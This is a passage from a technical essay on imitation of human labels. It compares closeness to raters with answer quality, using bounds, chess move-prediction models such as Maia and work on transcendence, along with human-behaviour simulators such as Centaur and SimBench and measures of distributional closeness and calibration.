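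Pinsker's inequality relates D to the training loss. It states that D is at most √(KL/2), where KL is the KL divergence from h to q, which equals the model's log loss minus the entropy of h. If the log loss is 0.02 nats above the entropy, D is at most 0.1, so the model's value is within 0.1 of the raters' value.

When a model copies people exactly, D is zero and the model's average value equals the raters' under every utility, even though the data contain no utilities. Whether its users care about accuracy, politeness or brevity, the model does as well as the raters. But the raters' value may be low. On the puzzle, for example, an exact copy is right 35 per cent of the time.

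The bound also limits how much more accurate than people a close copy of them can be. A model that answers the puzzle correctly 90 per cent of the time must be at a distance of at least 0.55 from the raters, so it cannot also be a close copy of them.

Even agreement with people can be treated as a utility, by letting u(x,y) be h(y|x), the probability that a new rater would give the same answer. On the puzzle or the poll, an exact copy of the pool then scores 0.485, and always giving the mode scores 0.60. A company that wants a model to name one logo that as many customers as possible will like should choose the mode, but a company that wants to simulate customers whose choices vary as real ones do should choose the copy.

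Closeness and value can occur in any combination:

| | High value | Low value |
|---|---|---|
| **Close to the raters** | Drawing from h on the capital of Italy, when 98 people in 100 know it is Rome (distance 0, value 0.98) | Drawing from h on the puzzle (distance 0, value 0.35) |
| **Far from the raters** | Always answering "102" to 17 × 6 (distance 0.45, value 1) | Always answering "10 cents" to the puzzle (distance 0.40, value 0) |

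The bound is weaker when a model's answers affect what it has to answer next, as in a conversation or a game. Suppose a model departs from what people would do on one step in a hundred in situations that people usually reach. Over 50 steps, the chance of at least one departure is almost 40 per cent. After a departure, the model may be in a situation that its data don't cover, where it could depart far more often. If every step from the first departure onwards were worthless, the model would lose about 22 per cent of the possible value on average, compared with 1 per cent if the steps were separate items.

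Foster, Block and Misra (2024) explain in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the worst-case loss can grow with the square of the number of steps when we measure closeness one step at a time. They get better guarantees by comparing whole sequences. The original bound then applies to a sequence as one long answer, but small differences at each step can add up to a large distance between sequences.

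### When any correct answer will do

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* that most question answering should aim for value rather than closeness. A mathematics question can have millions of correct solutions that differ only in wording or method, and a model needs to produce just one. In their setting, a *demonstrator* gives one answer to each training question, and the model succeeds if it gives any correct answer. They call an answer's score its reward, which we have called utility.

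Good answers can be easy to learn even when copying the demonstrator is impossible. Suppose every answer to every question is correct. Any model then has a value of 1 before it has seen any data. But if there are infinitely many questions and the demonstrator has an arbitrary favourite answer to each, no finite number of examples is enough to predict the favourites on new questions.

A model can learn about new questions from old ones only if we assume some connection between them. One common assumption is that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a limited set of candidates. Joshi and colleagues instead assume that the true utility belongs to a known, finite list, and they let the demonstrator choose answers in any way. In their example, they model what makes a solution correct, whereas the usual approach would model how particular students write solutions. They prove that their assumption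 is weaker when the demonstrator always gives a best possible answer.

*Likelihood maximisation* means choosing the candidate policy that gives the highest probability to the full set of labels, or equivalently the lowest total log loss. It works well when the demonstrator's policy is on a short list of candidates, because with enough examples the chosen policy gets close to the demonstrator's and the bound on value applies. Joshi and colleagues show that the method can fail when we know only a list of possible utilities.

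In the paper's first example, every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and two rules might describe which are correct. Under the first rule, only 0 is correct, and under the second, both are. The first rule is true, so the demonstrator always answers 0. A policy that answers 0 to every question in the data and 1 to every other question is a legitimate candidate, because all its answers are correct under the second rule. It also predicts the data perfectly, so it has the highest possible likelihood. But if nearly all later questions are new, it will nearly always be wrong. The sensible policy of always answering 0 has the same likelihood, so the example shows only that likelihood gives no basis for choosing between the two policies.

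Likelihood maximisation can still choose a false rule when each rule is allowed only one policy, which picks evenly among the answers the rule accepts. Suppose there is one question with 20 possible answers. The true rule accepts 11 of them and a false rule accepts 10. The rules share one answer, which the demonstrator always gives. The true rule's policy gives this answer with probability 1/11, and the false rule's policy with probability 1/10. Likelihood maximisation therefore chooses the false rule, however many examples it has, and the resulting model answers correctly one time in ten.

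Both failures depend on the choice of candidate policies. The first set allows any behaviour on new questions, and the second contains no copy of the demonstrator. Neither failure shows that a large language model trained with log loss will fail, since such a model tends to answer new questions in some ways rather than others. Joshi and colleagues leave open when their method would do better in practice.

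That method doesn't try to estimate how often the demonstrator gives each answer. It keeps a weight for every rule on the list, starting at 1, and goes through the examples one at a time:

1. It answers the next question with whichever answer has the most support, counting the total weight of the rules that accept it.
2. It sees the demonstrator's answer and sets the weight of every rule that rejects this answer to zero.
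3. It doubles the weight of every rule that accepts the demonstrator's answer but rejects its own.

The learner gets no feedback on whether its own answer was correct. Even so, if the demonstrator is always right and the list contains N rules, the learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes. The total weight starts at N and never rises, because the learner's answer had at least as much support as the demonstrator's, so step 2 removes at least as much weight as step 3 adds. The true rule always accepts the demonstrator's answer, so step 2 never removes it, and its weight doubles each time the learner makes a mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2^M, which can't be more than N. With 1,024 rules, the learner makes at most ten mistakes. In the example with answers 0 and 1, the learner answers 0 from the start, because both rules accept 0 and only one accepts 1.

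If the demonstrator is sometimes wrong, the learner changes the weights more gently. Given enough examples, the learner's value is then very likely to be at least the demonstrator's value minus a small margin ε. The number of examples it needs grows with log N and 1/ε² (or 1/ε if the demonstrator always gives a best possible answer), but doesn't depend on how many answers are possible. The method is hard to use in practice mainly because a direct implementation has to keep a weight for every rule, and a neural network can represent far too many rules for that.

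This method wouldn't solve the puzzle, because it is guaranteed only to do about as well as the people who supplied the labels. Suppose the list contains one rule that accepts only "10 cents" and another that accepts only "5 cents". The guarantee has to hold whichever rule is true, so the learner has to answer "10 cents" nearly 60 per cent of the time and "5 cents" nearly 35 per cent of the time, which means copying the raters almost exactly. It can depart from them only when the list contains some information about which answers could be correct.

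A model that answered the puzzle with both "10 cents" and "5 cents" would always include the correct price, though someone would still have to check which it was. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) considers a question with two possible answers, where the demonstrator gives the correct one only slightly more than half the time. A learner that has to pick one answer needs a great many examples to find out which is more common, but a learner allowed two answers can give both.

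Checking answers during training can help even more. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three possible answers and infinitely many possible rules. All the rules except one accept answer 1 to every question, along with either 2 or 3 depending on the question. The exception accepts 2 and 3 to every question but never 1. A learner that can check once whether 1 is correct can answer every later question correctly, by always answering 1 if it is and 2 if it isn't. But a demonstrator who never answers 1 could give the same 2s and 3s under either kind of rule, so no number of such demonstrations can show the learner whether 1 is correct.

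## Chess: the same human games judged by two standards

Chess has far more human data than the puzzle, and researchers can measure the quality of an answer without asking how many people chose it. An item is a board position, the rater is the player whose turn it is, and the label is the move they play. Lichess, a free chess website, makes its games public, and its users had played over a billion by 2020. Researchers judge a move by the player's chance of winning, which serves as the utility. They estimate that chance before and after the move with an *engine*, a program that plays far better than any person.

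Lichess also gives each player a rating, which rises with wins and falls with losses. The average was 1525 in 2020, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 75 per cent. A model trained on these games can therefore be good at predicting what people play or good at winning.

### Predicting the move a person will play

McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) introduced Maia, a program that predicts human moves, in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*. They sorted Lichess games into nine bands by the players' ratings, from 1100 to 1900, and trained a separate neural network on 12 million games from each band. They then took 10,000 other games from each band and counted how often a network's most probable move was the one the person had played. They left out any move made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. They also left out the first ten moves of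 each game (five by each player), because people often play openings from memory.

The networks matched between 46 and just under 53 per cent of moves. The lowest score came when the network trained on 1900-rated players predicted the moves of 1100-rated players. Each network did best on players rated close to those it was trained on. Existing engines did worse. Versions of Stockfish, a leading engine, matched 33 to 41 per cent of moves, and the best version of Leela, which learns by playing against itself, matched 46 per cent.

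Websites often weaken an engine for human opponents by limiting how many moves ahead it looks, but this did not make Stockfish's moves more like a weak player's. A weakened engine may lose as often as a beginner while making different mistakes. Every version tested predicted strong players' moves better than weak players' moves, and the version that looked furthest ahead was the best predictor for players at almost every level.

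Leela also uses *tree search*, playing out possible continuations before choosing a move. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues added a small amount of search to Maia, its accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. This may be because search finds flaws in natural-looking moves, so the program rejects moves that many people would have played.

Search doesn't always reduce accuracy, however. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes a program called Allie, whose accuracy was 55.7 per cent without search and 55.9 per cent with a form of search that adapts to the position. The gain is tiny, but it shows that Maia's large drop in accuracy came from how the program searched rather than from search itself.

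### From Maia to Maia-3

*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the separate networks with a single one that takes both players' ratings as input. On the test set, it matched 53.25 per cent of the players' moves, compared with 51.39 per cent for the best of the original networks. Its predictions were also more consistent across ratings. The probability of the correct move should rise steadily as players get stronger. The original networks' predictions followed that pattern in 1 per cent of sampled positions, and Maia-2's did in 27 per cent.

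Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, introduced Maia-3, which matched 57.1 per cent of moves. We can't compare this figure directly with the 2020 results, because the test positions are different. But the paper also gives scores for the earlier programs on the same 884,049 positions:

| Program | Moves matched |
|---|---|
| Maia, using the network closest to the player's rating | 51.6% |
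| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

These positions come from blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes. That puts Maia-2 at a disadvantage, because it learned from slower games. *Matilda* (2026), a paper from outside the Maia-3 project, compared the two models on slower games. Maia-3 was still ahead in every rating band listed, by 3 to 10 percentage points. It matched 52.1 per cent of moves by players rated 900 to 1200 and 61.2 per cent of moves by those rated 2500 to 2800. So the reported 57.1 per cent looks sound as an average for blitz, but accuracy depends a good deal on the players' ratings.

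### Why the ceiling is below 100 per cent

A program that names one move per position can't match two people who play different moves in it. The best it can do is to name the most common move every time, so its highest possible accuracy is

average over positions of max h(y|x),

where the maximum runs over the legal moves y.

This ceiling depends on what information the program is given. Suppose half the players who reach a position are weak and half are strong, and they all choose either move A or move B. Seventy per cent of the weak players choose A, but only 20 per cent of the strong players do. Without the players' ratings, the program does best by always predicting B, which 55 per cent of all the players choose. If it is also given the ratings, it can predict A for the weak players and B for the strong ones, and be right 75 per cent of the time.

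Other information can raise the ceiling in the same way. Showing Maia the previous twelve moves added about 3 percentage points to its accuracy, although under the rules of chess most of that history is irrelevant to which move is best. The history helps because a player's last few moves partly reveal their plans.

Knowing how much time a player has left also helps predict their moves. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) compared Maia-3 with a program that also takes the time remaining as input. The new program was 1.34 percentage points more accurate overall and 4.92 points more accurate when players were very short of time. Maia-3 had no training on such positions, which partly explains the gap. But scrambling the new program's time input removed 4.3 of the 4.92 points, so most of its advantage in those positions depended on knowing the time remaining.

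Nobody knows the highest accuracy a model could reach at predicting human moves, because estimating it would take many labels per position, and most middlegame positions occur only once. Using the clock improved accuracy, so 57.1 per cent was not the limit for predicting human moves in general, but even a perfect copy of the human policy would fail to match many moves.

A perfect copy doesn't get the best score for matching moves. *UniMaia* (2026) distinguishes top-move accuracy, which checks whether the program's most probable move is the one the person played, from expected accuracy, which is the probability the program gave to that move. Even expected accuracy is highest when the program puts all its probability on the most common move instead of giving honest probabilities, for the same reason that always answering "10 cents" matched the most raters on the puzzle.

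### Individual players

Knowing who is playing should raise the ceiling on accuracy further. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) adapted a version of Maia-2 to individual players using 20 games from each, in *Learning to Imitate with Less*. Its accuracy at predicting moves rose from 51.4 to 53.2 per cent, about as much as earlier researchers had gained from 5,000 games per player. Tang and colleagues argue that a rating captures only one part of how someone plays, since one player can be aggressive and another, equally strong, defensive.

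It is less clear that matching moves measures style well. A player who varies between two openings has a recognisable habit, but a program that varies between them in the same proportions will often choose a different one from the player in a particular game. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, argue that the usual measure penalises this natural variation. They adapted Maia-2 to 16 leading players, including Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov, and scored the results in two ways. The first was the share of moves matched. For the second, they placed each move on a two-dimensional map, using the board before and after it, and divided the map into 225 cells. They compared how often the player's moves and the program's moves fell into each cell, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

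Adding tree search cut the share of moves matched from 45.5 to 26.3 per cent, but it also brought the model closer to the player's pattern of moves, reducing the distance from 0.141 to 0.101.

The second result is weak evidence that search improved style. The map pools moves from many positions, so a program could choose the wrong move in nearly all of them and still produce the right overall pattern. Sogliuzzo and colleagues acknowledge that search and the compression onto a map may have smoothed out differences. The program without search always played its most probable move. Drawing moves from its probabilities instead would have shown whether the benefit came from search or just from added variety. A distance of 0.101 is also still far from a close match. A player's own games, split into two sets, differed by 0.046 on average, and the two most similar players in the study were 0.101 apart.

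Hanna (2026), in *Amadeus*, modelled eight elite players and compared simulated games between them with real games held out of the training data. One method mainly improved the match to their real wins, draws and losses, and another mainly the match to their choice of openings. A program can therefore resemble a player in one respect but not another, and a single score for matched moves doesn't show which.

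### Can a model beat everyone it learned from?

The second standard judges a model by how good its moves are, regardless of what people would have played. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model trained only to predict human moves could play better than all the people who supplied them. They consider N experts with policies h_1 to h_N, each equally likely to label any item. A perfectly trained model learns the average of these policies, which is h. They call it *transcendence* when the model's average reward is higher than the best expert's. In our terms, reward is utility and average reward is value.

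Drawing answers from h can't achieve this. Value is an average over answers, so the value of a mixture is the average of the values of its parts:

V(h) = (1/N) Σ V(h_i) ≤ max V(h_i).

A model that copies the mixture of ten experts' answers is right as often as the experts are on average, so it can't be right more often than the best of them. If the experts are right between 30 and 70 per cent of the time, the model's accuracy also falls in that range.

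The proof applies to separate items, but the moves in a chess game are connected. Suppose a game requires two good moves in a row, and one player always finds the first but never the second, while another does the reverse. Both players always lose, but a program that picks one of them at random to copy for each move will win a quarter of its games. The proof alone therefore doesn't settle what would happen in chess, and Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment.

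### Low temperature as a vote

Language models commonly have a setting called *temperature*, written τ, which controls how much they favour their most probable answers. The usual formula raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

q_τ(y|x) = q(y|x)^(1/τ) / Σ q(z|x)^(1/τ),

where the sum runs over all the possible answers z. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as they are. As the temperature approaches 0, the model comes to give its most probable answer every time. (Zhang and colleagues write the formula slightly differently in their proofs, but it has the same limit.)

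Suppose two players face a position with one good move. Each plays it 40 per cent of the time, but the first otherwise makes blunder X and the second makes blunder Y. Averaged over both players, the good move has a probability of 40 per cent and each blunder has 30 per cent. A model that samples from this average plays the good move 40 per cent of the time, no better than either player. At a temperature of 0.5 this rises to 47 per cent, at 0.1 it rises to 90 per cent, and at 0.001 the model practically always plays the good move.

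Zhang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote among the experts. Unlike in an ordinary vote, each player splits one vote among the moves in proportion to how often they would play them. If the two players had each voted only for their favourite move, the good move would have received no votes.

The paper proves that low temperature beats the best expert in two idealised cases:

- **One expert who makes random errors.** The expert plays the best move except for a fraction ρ of the time, when he or she picks any legal move at random. If ρ is 0.3 and there are 30 legal moves, the best move has a probability of 71 per cent and each of the others has 1 per cent. The model can remove the errors even though it learned from only one person.
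- **Several experts with different strengths.** Each expert plays perfectly in one kind of position and randomly in all others. With ten experts and 30 legal moves, the best move has an average probability of 13 per cent and each of the others has 3 per cent. A model that always plays the most probable move is then perfect everywhere, although each expert is good at only a tenth of the positions.

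In both cases, different people make different mistakes. If both players in the earlier example had preferred blunder X, lowering the temperature would have made the model play it every time, just as a majority vote gives the wrong answer when most raters make the same error.

### The experiment with capped ratings

Zhang and colleagues trained models with 50 million parameters (adjustable numbers) on Lichess games from 2023 and called them ChessFormer. Monroe and colleagues' *Chessformer*, the 2026 network design behind Maia-3, is a different system. The capital F doesn't reliably distinguish the two, since Hanna writes "ChessFormer" for the 2026 design.

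The 2024 models learned to continue written records of games, one character at a time. They received no picture of the board, no rules and no player ratings. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The researchers then rated each model by having it play 300 games against three levels of Stockfish. A model lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

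At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, though elsewhere the paper gives about 1450 for the first model. A player rated 1500 is expected to score about 95 per cent against one rated 1000, so the first model was much stronger than the best players in its data. Both models surpassed the best players in their data only at low temperatures, as the theory predicted. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass its data at any temperature.

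To see where the improvement came from, the researchers examined 100 games played by the weakest-data model against the easiest level of Stockfish. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the model's estimated chance of winning by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 points in some positions. That fits how weak players tend to lose, by playing reasonably for a while and then making a serious mistake. At the low temperature, the model still chose the engine's top-ranked move only 30 per cent of the time, up from 23 per cent.

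Zhang and colleagues claim only that the model filtered out errors. The experiment gives no evidence that it could find a move no human expert would think of.

### The need for varied data

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed to surpass its data because a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes, whereas a 1000-rated player does resemble a 1500-rated player who makes them. To test whether variety mattered, they took positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of games and measured the entropy of the moves people chose. The moves were most varied in the data capped at 1000 and least varied in the data capped at 1500.

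This is consistent with their explanation but doesn't establish it. Entropy measures how much people's moves differ, not whether their mistakes cancel out. Two equally popular moves could both be blunders. Common positions also come mostly from openings and endgames, while many decisive mistakes happen in between. And the experiment compared only three models, and the first two stopped at around 1500. Perhaps a model of this size, trained without being shown the board position, can't play much better than that, whoever's games it is trained on. Training a larger model on the data capped at 1500 would help distinguish these explanations.

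Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested variety more directly in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They built a web of facts about fictional people and places, created simulated experts who each held some true and some false beliefs about them, and trained language models on what the experts wrote. The paper describes three ways a model can do better than its sources.

*Skill denoising* is the vote described above. In one test, 100 experts each knew only 20 per cent of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. A model trained on their writing answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 it was only about as accurate as a single expert.

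*Skill selection* works when people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90 per cent of the time in their own field and 20 per cent in the other's. If questions are split evenly between the fields, each is right 55 per cent of the time overall. Suppose also that each writes 90 per cent of the text about their own field. A model that copies the text in each field is then right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 83 per cent of the time, which is better than either expert, even at temperature 1. This doesn't contradict the earlier proof, which assumed that every expert was equally likely to answer every question. Selection can also work despite errors that most non-experts share, provided that the experts write enough of the text.

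Abreu and colleagues prove that, with two experts, this route works only if the better expert on a topic is, on the whole, the one who writes more about it. This condition is not sufficient, because if one expert is better at everything and writes slightly more about everything, the mixture is still worse than that expert alone. In the simulations, models came close to perfect accuracy when there were enough experts, even if each knew only 1 per cent of the facts.

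*Skill generalisation* means answering a question that none of the experts could. One expert may know who Anna's mother is and another may know where that woman was born, but neither knows both, so the model has to combine the two facts to say where Anna's mother was born. This was much harder. The model answered 34 per cent of such questions correctly, compared with 20 per cent for a simple shortcut based on which answers were most common. Its accuracy rose above 60 per cent when it wrote out the intermediate fact first, which Abreu and colleagues regard as turning the problem back into one of selection. Their list leaves out the discovery of entirely new skills, and all their evidence comes from an artificial world in which they could control who made which errors.

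### One blunder, two scores

McIlroy-Young and colleagues define a blunder as a move that lowers a player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. They found that Maia predicted human moves of almost every quality, including blunders, better than Leela did. This is a success for a program meant to predict people, although playing the same blunders would be a failure for a program meant to win.

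Consider a position in which 70 per cent of players find a safe move that keeps their chance of winning at 50 per cent. The other 30 per cent make a blunder that reduces it to 10 per cent. The first program in the table blunders as often as people do, and the second almost never does:

| How often the program blunders | Log loss (lower is better) | Chance of matching a new player | Average chance of winning |
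|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.61 | 58% | 38% |
| 1% | 1.39 | 70% | 50% |

A program that makes the blunder as often as humans do gets the best possible log loss, but its winning chances fall by 12 percentage points. The usual test for programs like Maia counts how often the program's move matches the human's, and the program that rarely blunders scores higher on it. But if 60 per cent of players made the blunder, a program could match the most moves by always making it, as with the popular wrong answer to the puzzle.

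Monroe and colleagues used the same network design for both purposes, training a separate network for each. Maia-3 was trained on human games. The other network, trained on games that Leela had played against itself, raised Leela's rating by more than 100 points and helped it beat Stockfish in several tournaments. They conclude that being compatible with people and performing well need not be opposing goals. This is true of the design, which improved both kinds of program, but in the position above no single set of move probabilities could have both the best log loss and the best chance of winning.

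## When reproducing people is the aim, and how closeness is measured

Maia's human-like mistakes are a strength because its purpose is to predict people. Several other kinds of model share that purpose. A psychologist who wants to understand why most people answer "10 cents" needs a model that also tends to answer "10 cents". A polling firm that replaces some of its respondents with a language model needs the model to reproduce the full split between logos A, B and C. A company that tests a product on simulated users wants them to get confused where real users would. For some judgements, such as whether a joke is funny, there may be no correct answer, so a model can only be right or wrong about how people respond.

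Ying and colleagues add that people work more easily with a machine whose next action they can predict, and that people's answers can be worth modelling even when a correct answer exists. Their example is "The Dress", a photograph of a dress whose colours people disagreed about. Anyone can measure the real colours, but the disagreement reveals something about human vision.

They distinguish *human-level* performance, which means being right at least as often as people are, from *human-like* performance, which means having errors, uncertainty and a spread of answers similar to people's. Suppose a model answers the puzzle correctly 35 per cent of the time and otherwise names a random wrong price other than 10 cents. Its accuracy matches people's, but its total variation distance from them is 0.60 because it never makes their most common mistake. A model that always answers "5 cents" is far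 more accurate than people, and its distance from them is only slightly larger, at 0.65.

### Centaur, a model of people in psychology experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, describe a language model trained to predict what people do in psychology experiments. (A later version is called *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.) They rewrote 160 experiments as text, including each participant's choices. The resulting collection, Psych-101, contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people.

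Centaur is built on Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta. The researchers kept Llama's parameters fixed and trained a small set of extra ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number. They calculated the training loss only on the words that recorded people's choices, so the model learned to predict the choices rather than the instructions.

They kept a tenth of the participants out of training and measured log loss on those participants' choices. For comparison, they used the original Llama and a collection of specialised models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. They then tried experiments that differed more and more from the training data:

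| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choice between three gambling options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a subject left out of the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A log loss of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent, compared with 56 or 57 per cent for the other two. Centaur beat the specialised model on all but one of the familiar experiments.

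The logical reasoning result is weaker than the improvement over Llama suggests. A log loss of 1.65 corresponds to giving the person's actual answer a probability of about 19 per cent. The questions came from the American law school admission test, which normally offers five options. If the experiment did too, a model that gave every option the same probability would have done slightly better, at 1.61.

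The other figures show that Centaur predicts people better than the models it was compared with. To see how close it is to a perfect copy, we would also need the entropy of people's choices. That is hard to estimate here because what a participant does next depends on everything that has happened to them so far, and few participants have the same history.

In the tests above, Centaur received the participant's real earlier choices. Binz and colleagues also had it complete three tasks using its own earlier choices, so that any differences from human behavior could build up. In a game with two slot machines, it earned about as much as people did and explored the less familiar machine to a similar degree. In another task, some people repeat whatever was rewarded, some plan ahead, and some do both. Centaur's runs included all three patterns, so it reproduced some of the variety among people instead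 of imitating one average participant.

Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition, and critics dispute this claim. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical concerns about Centaur as a candidate for such a theory, and questions the idea that reproducing people's behaviour indicates a similar underlying mechanism. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) is about the limits of prediction as explanation.

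In the puzzle, a list with the entries 60, 35 and 5 per cent predicts the pool's answers perfectly without explaining any of them. A theory that people do the easy subtraction and don't check it would explain the popular mistake, and might also help us work out which changes to the prices would make it less common. Centaur is much more than a list, because it can handle tasks it hasn't seen, but that is evidence that it predicts people's answers well, not that it explains them. Ying and colleagues point out more generally that a system can give human-like answers through a process nothing like a person's.

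Binz and colleagues also found similarities between Centaur and people that go beyond their choices. People took longer over choices that were harder for Centaur to predict, and this relationship was stronger than for Llama or the specialised models. Centaur's internal activity also predicted brain scans of people doing one of the tasks better than Llama's did. Neither result identifies the steps by which people or Centaur reach an answer, so the case for Centaur as a tool for predicting behaviour is much stronger than the case for it as a theory.

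### SimBench, a test of simulated groups

Survey researchers usually want to know how a whole group would answer. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets of multiple-choice questions to test how well language models predict this. The datasets include opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, gambles, personality tests and ratings of jokes, with participants from more than 130 countries. Each question comes with a description of the group that answered it, such as American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and the model predicts the share of the group that chose each option.

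The score compares the model's total variation distance from people with that of a uniform guess, which gives every option the same probability:

S = 100 × (1 − model's distance / uniform guess's distance).

A perfect prediction scores 100, a uniform guess scores 0, and anything worse is negative. On the poll, the uniform guess is at a distance of 0.283, so a model that predicts 70, 25 and 5 per cent, at a distance of 0.1, would score 65. (The actual benchmark divides by the uniform guess's average distance over the whole dataset, because the formula breaks down on questions where people really are evenly split.)

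Hu and colleagues tested 45 models. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, most scored below 20, and ten did worse than the uniform guess. A score of 40.80 means that the model's predictions are about 59 per cent as far from people's answers as the uniform guess is. The predictions may be even further from the uniform guess, so the score doesn't show, as Hu and colleagues conclude, that they are closer to the uniform guess than to people's answers. The models date from early 2025 or before, and scores rose with model size, so newer models may well do better.

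The models were best at predicting opinions and self-descriptions, and worse at predicting choices in gambles and moral dilemmas. Even the best models often did worse than a uniform guess on conspiracy beliefs, jokes and a test of how manipulative people are. Giving models more time to reason made little difference. Claude's score fell by about one point, and another model's rose by about one.

Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after *instruction tuning*, the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed, but it helped less as people's answers became more varied, and it lowered scores on the most divided questions. The break-even point was at about 80 per cent of the maximum possible entropy. The poll's split is close to that point, at 75 per cent.

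A likely explanation is that instruction tuning makes a model better at understanding the question but also makes it concentrate on one answer. Hu and colleagues estimated these effects separately and found a gain of 6.46 points from better understanding and a loss of 1.74 from concentrating on one answer. However, they read probabilities directly from the raw models and asked the tuned models to write down percentages, which worked better for the tuned models. Part of the difference between raw and tuned models may therefore come from how they obtained the predictions.

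Centaur scored 8.54 on SimBench, while the ordinary instruction-tuned version of Llama scored 16.56 without any special training on psychology experiments. Centaur improved on the raw Llama mainly by keeping its ability to predict divided opinions, while the instruction-tuned version did best where people agreed. So Centaur's advantage on experiments like those it trained on didn't carry over to a broader range of questions.

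Predicting particular groups was harder than predicting everyone. When the description specified how religious people were, the score fell by 9.9 points on average, compared with 1.2 points for gender. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differed, so the drop would probably be smaller on typical questions. But someone who uses simulated respondents to find out how groups differ will be asking questions like the ones Hu and colleagues chose.

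### Measuring closeness on the poll

SimBench uses total variation distance and Centaur's tests use log loss. The choice matters, because different measures can rank the same models differently. Here are six possible predictions for the poll, the first of which is exactly right:

| Prediction for A, B, C | Log loss | KL divergence | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Total variation distance | Order of answers |
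|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 35%, 5% | 0.824 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Correct |
| 70%, 25%, 5% | 0.849 | 0.025 | 0.009 | 0.10 | Correct |
| 65%, 35%, 0% | infinite | infinite | 0.026 | 0.05 | Correct |
| 45%, 50%, 5% | 0.871 | 0.048 | 0.017 | 0.15 | A and B swapped |
| 90%, 8%, 2% | 1.143 | 0.319 | 0.093 | 0.30 | Correct |
| One third each | 1.099 | 0.275 | 0.113 | 0.28 | All tied |

*Log loss* and *KL divergence* always rank models in the same order on the same data, because they differ only by the entropy of people's answers, which is 0.824 here. Both heavily penalise a model for ruling out an answer that people give. The prediction of 65, 35 and 0 per cent is within five percentage points for every answer, but its penalty is infinite because some people chose C.

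*Jensen–Shannon divergence* avoids this by comparing both sets of probabilities with their average. If m = (h + q)/2, then

JSD(h, q) = ½ KL(h, m) + ½ KL(q, m),

where KL(h, m) is the divergence from h to m. Since m is above zero wherever h or q is, the result is always finite. With logarithms to base 2, as in the table, it runs from 0 to 1.

*Total variation distance* is the easiest to interpret. A distance of 0.10 means that 10 people in 100 would have to change their answer to match the prediction. A five-point error counts the same whether the prediction is 5 per cent instead of 10 or 50 per cent instead of 55. This makes the measure suitable for forecasting vote shares but not for predicting a rare and dangerous reaction.

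Another measure checks only whether a model ranks the answers in the same *order* as people do, and ignores the size of the gaps between them. Chen and colleagues recommend it in *Threading the Needle* as a complement to the other measures, partly because the exact shares depend so much on who the raters are. They also note that people sometimes find several answers acceptable, or none, and shares that must add up to 100 per cent can't record this. But order is a crude measure. It accepts a prediction of 90, 8 and 2 per cent even if the real shares are much closer together, as long as the order is right, and it rejects a prediction of 49 to 51 when people split 51 to 49.

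The choice of measure can change which prediction scores better. Of the last two predictions in the table, the uniform guess scores better on log loss, KL divergence and total variation distance, but the overconfident prediction scores better on Jensen–Shannon divergence and on order.

### Calibration over many items and spread on each

A model's probabilities can mean two different things. If a model gives "yes" and "no" 50 per cent each, those figures may be a prediction that people will split evenly, or they may reflect uncertainty about which answer everyone will give. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) argue in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* that researchers often confuse the two meanings, and that each needs a different test.

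The usual test of calibration treats the probability of the model's top answer as its confidence. It groups predictions with similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps. To test whether a model predicts how people's answers are spread, we instead have to compare its probability for each answer with the share of raters who gave that answer, separately for each item.

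A model can pass the calibration test and still be wrong about every question. Suppose that 90 per cent of people answer "yes" to half of the questions in a survey and 50 per cent do to the other half. Overall, 70 per cent of answers are "yes", so a model that predicts 70 per cent "yes" for every question is perfectly calibrated. But its total variation distance from people is 0.2 on every question.

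A model that perfectly predicts how people's answers split can also do badly on a calibration test. If people split 60 to 40 on every question, the model always gives its top answer a probability of 60 per cent. When the gold labels are majority votes, that answer is correct every time, so the measured calibration error is 40 percentage points.
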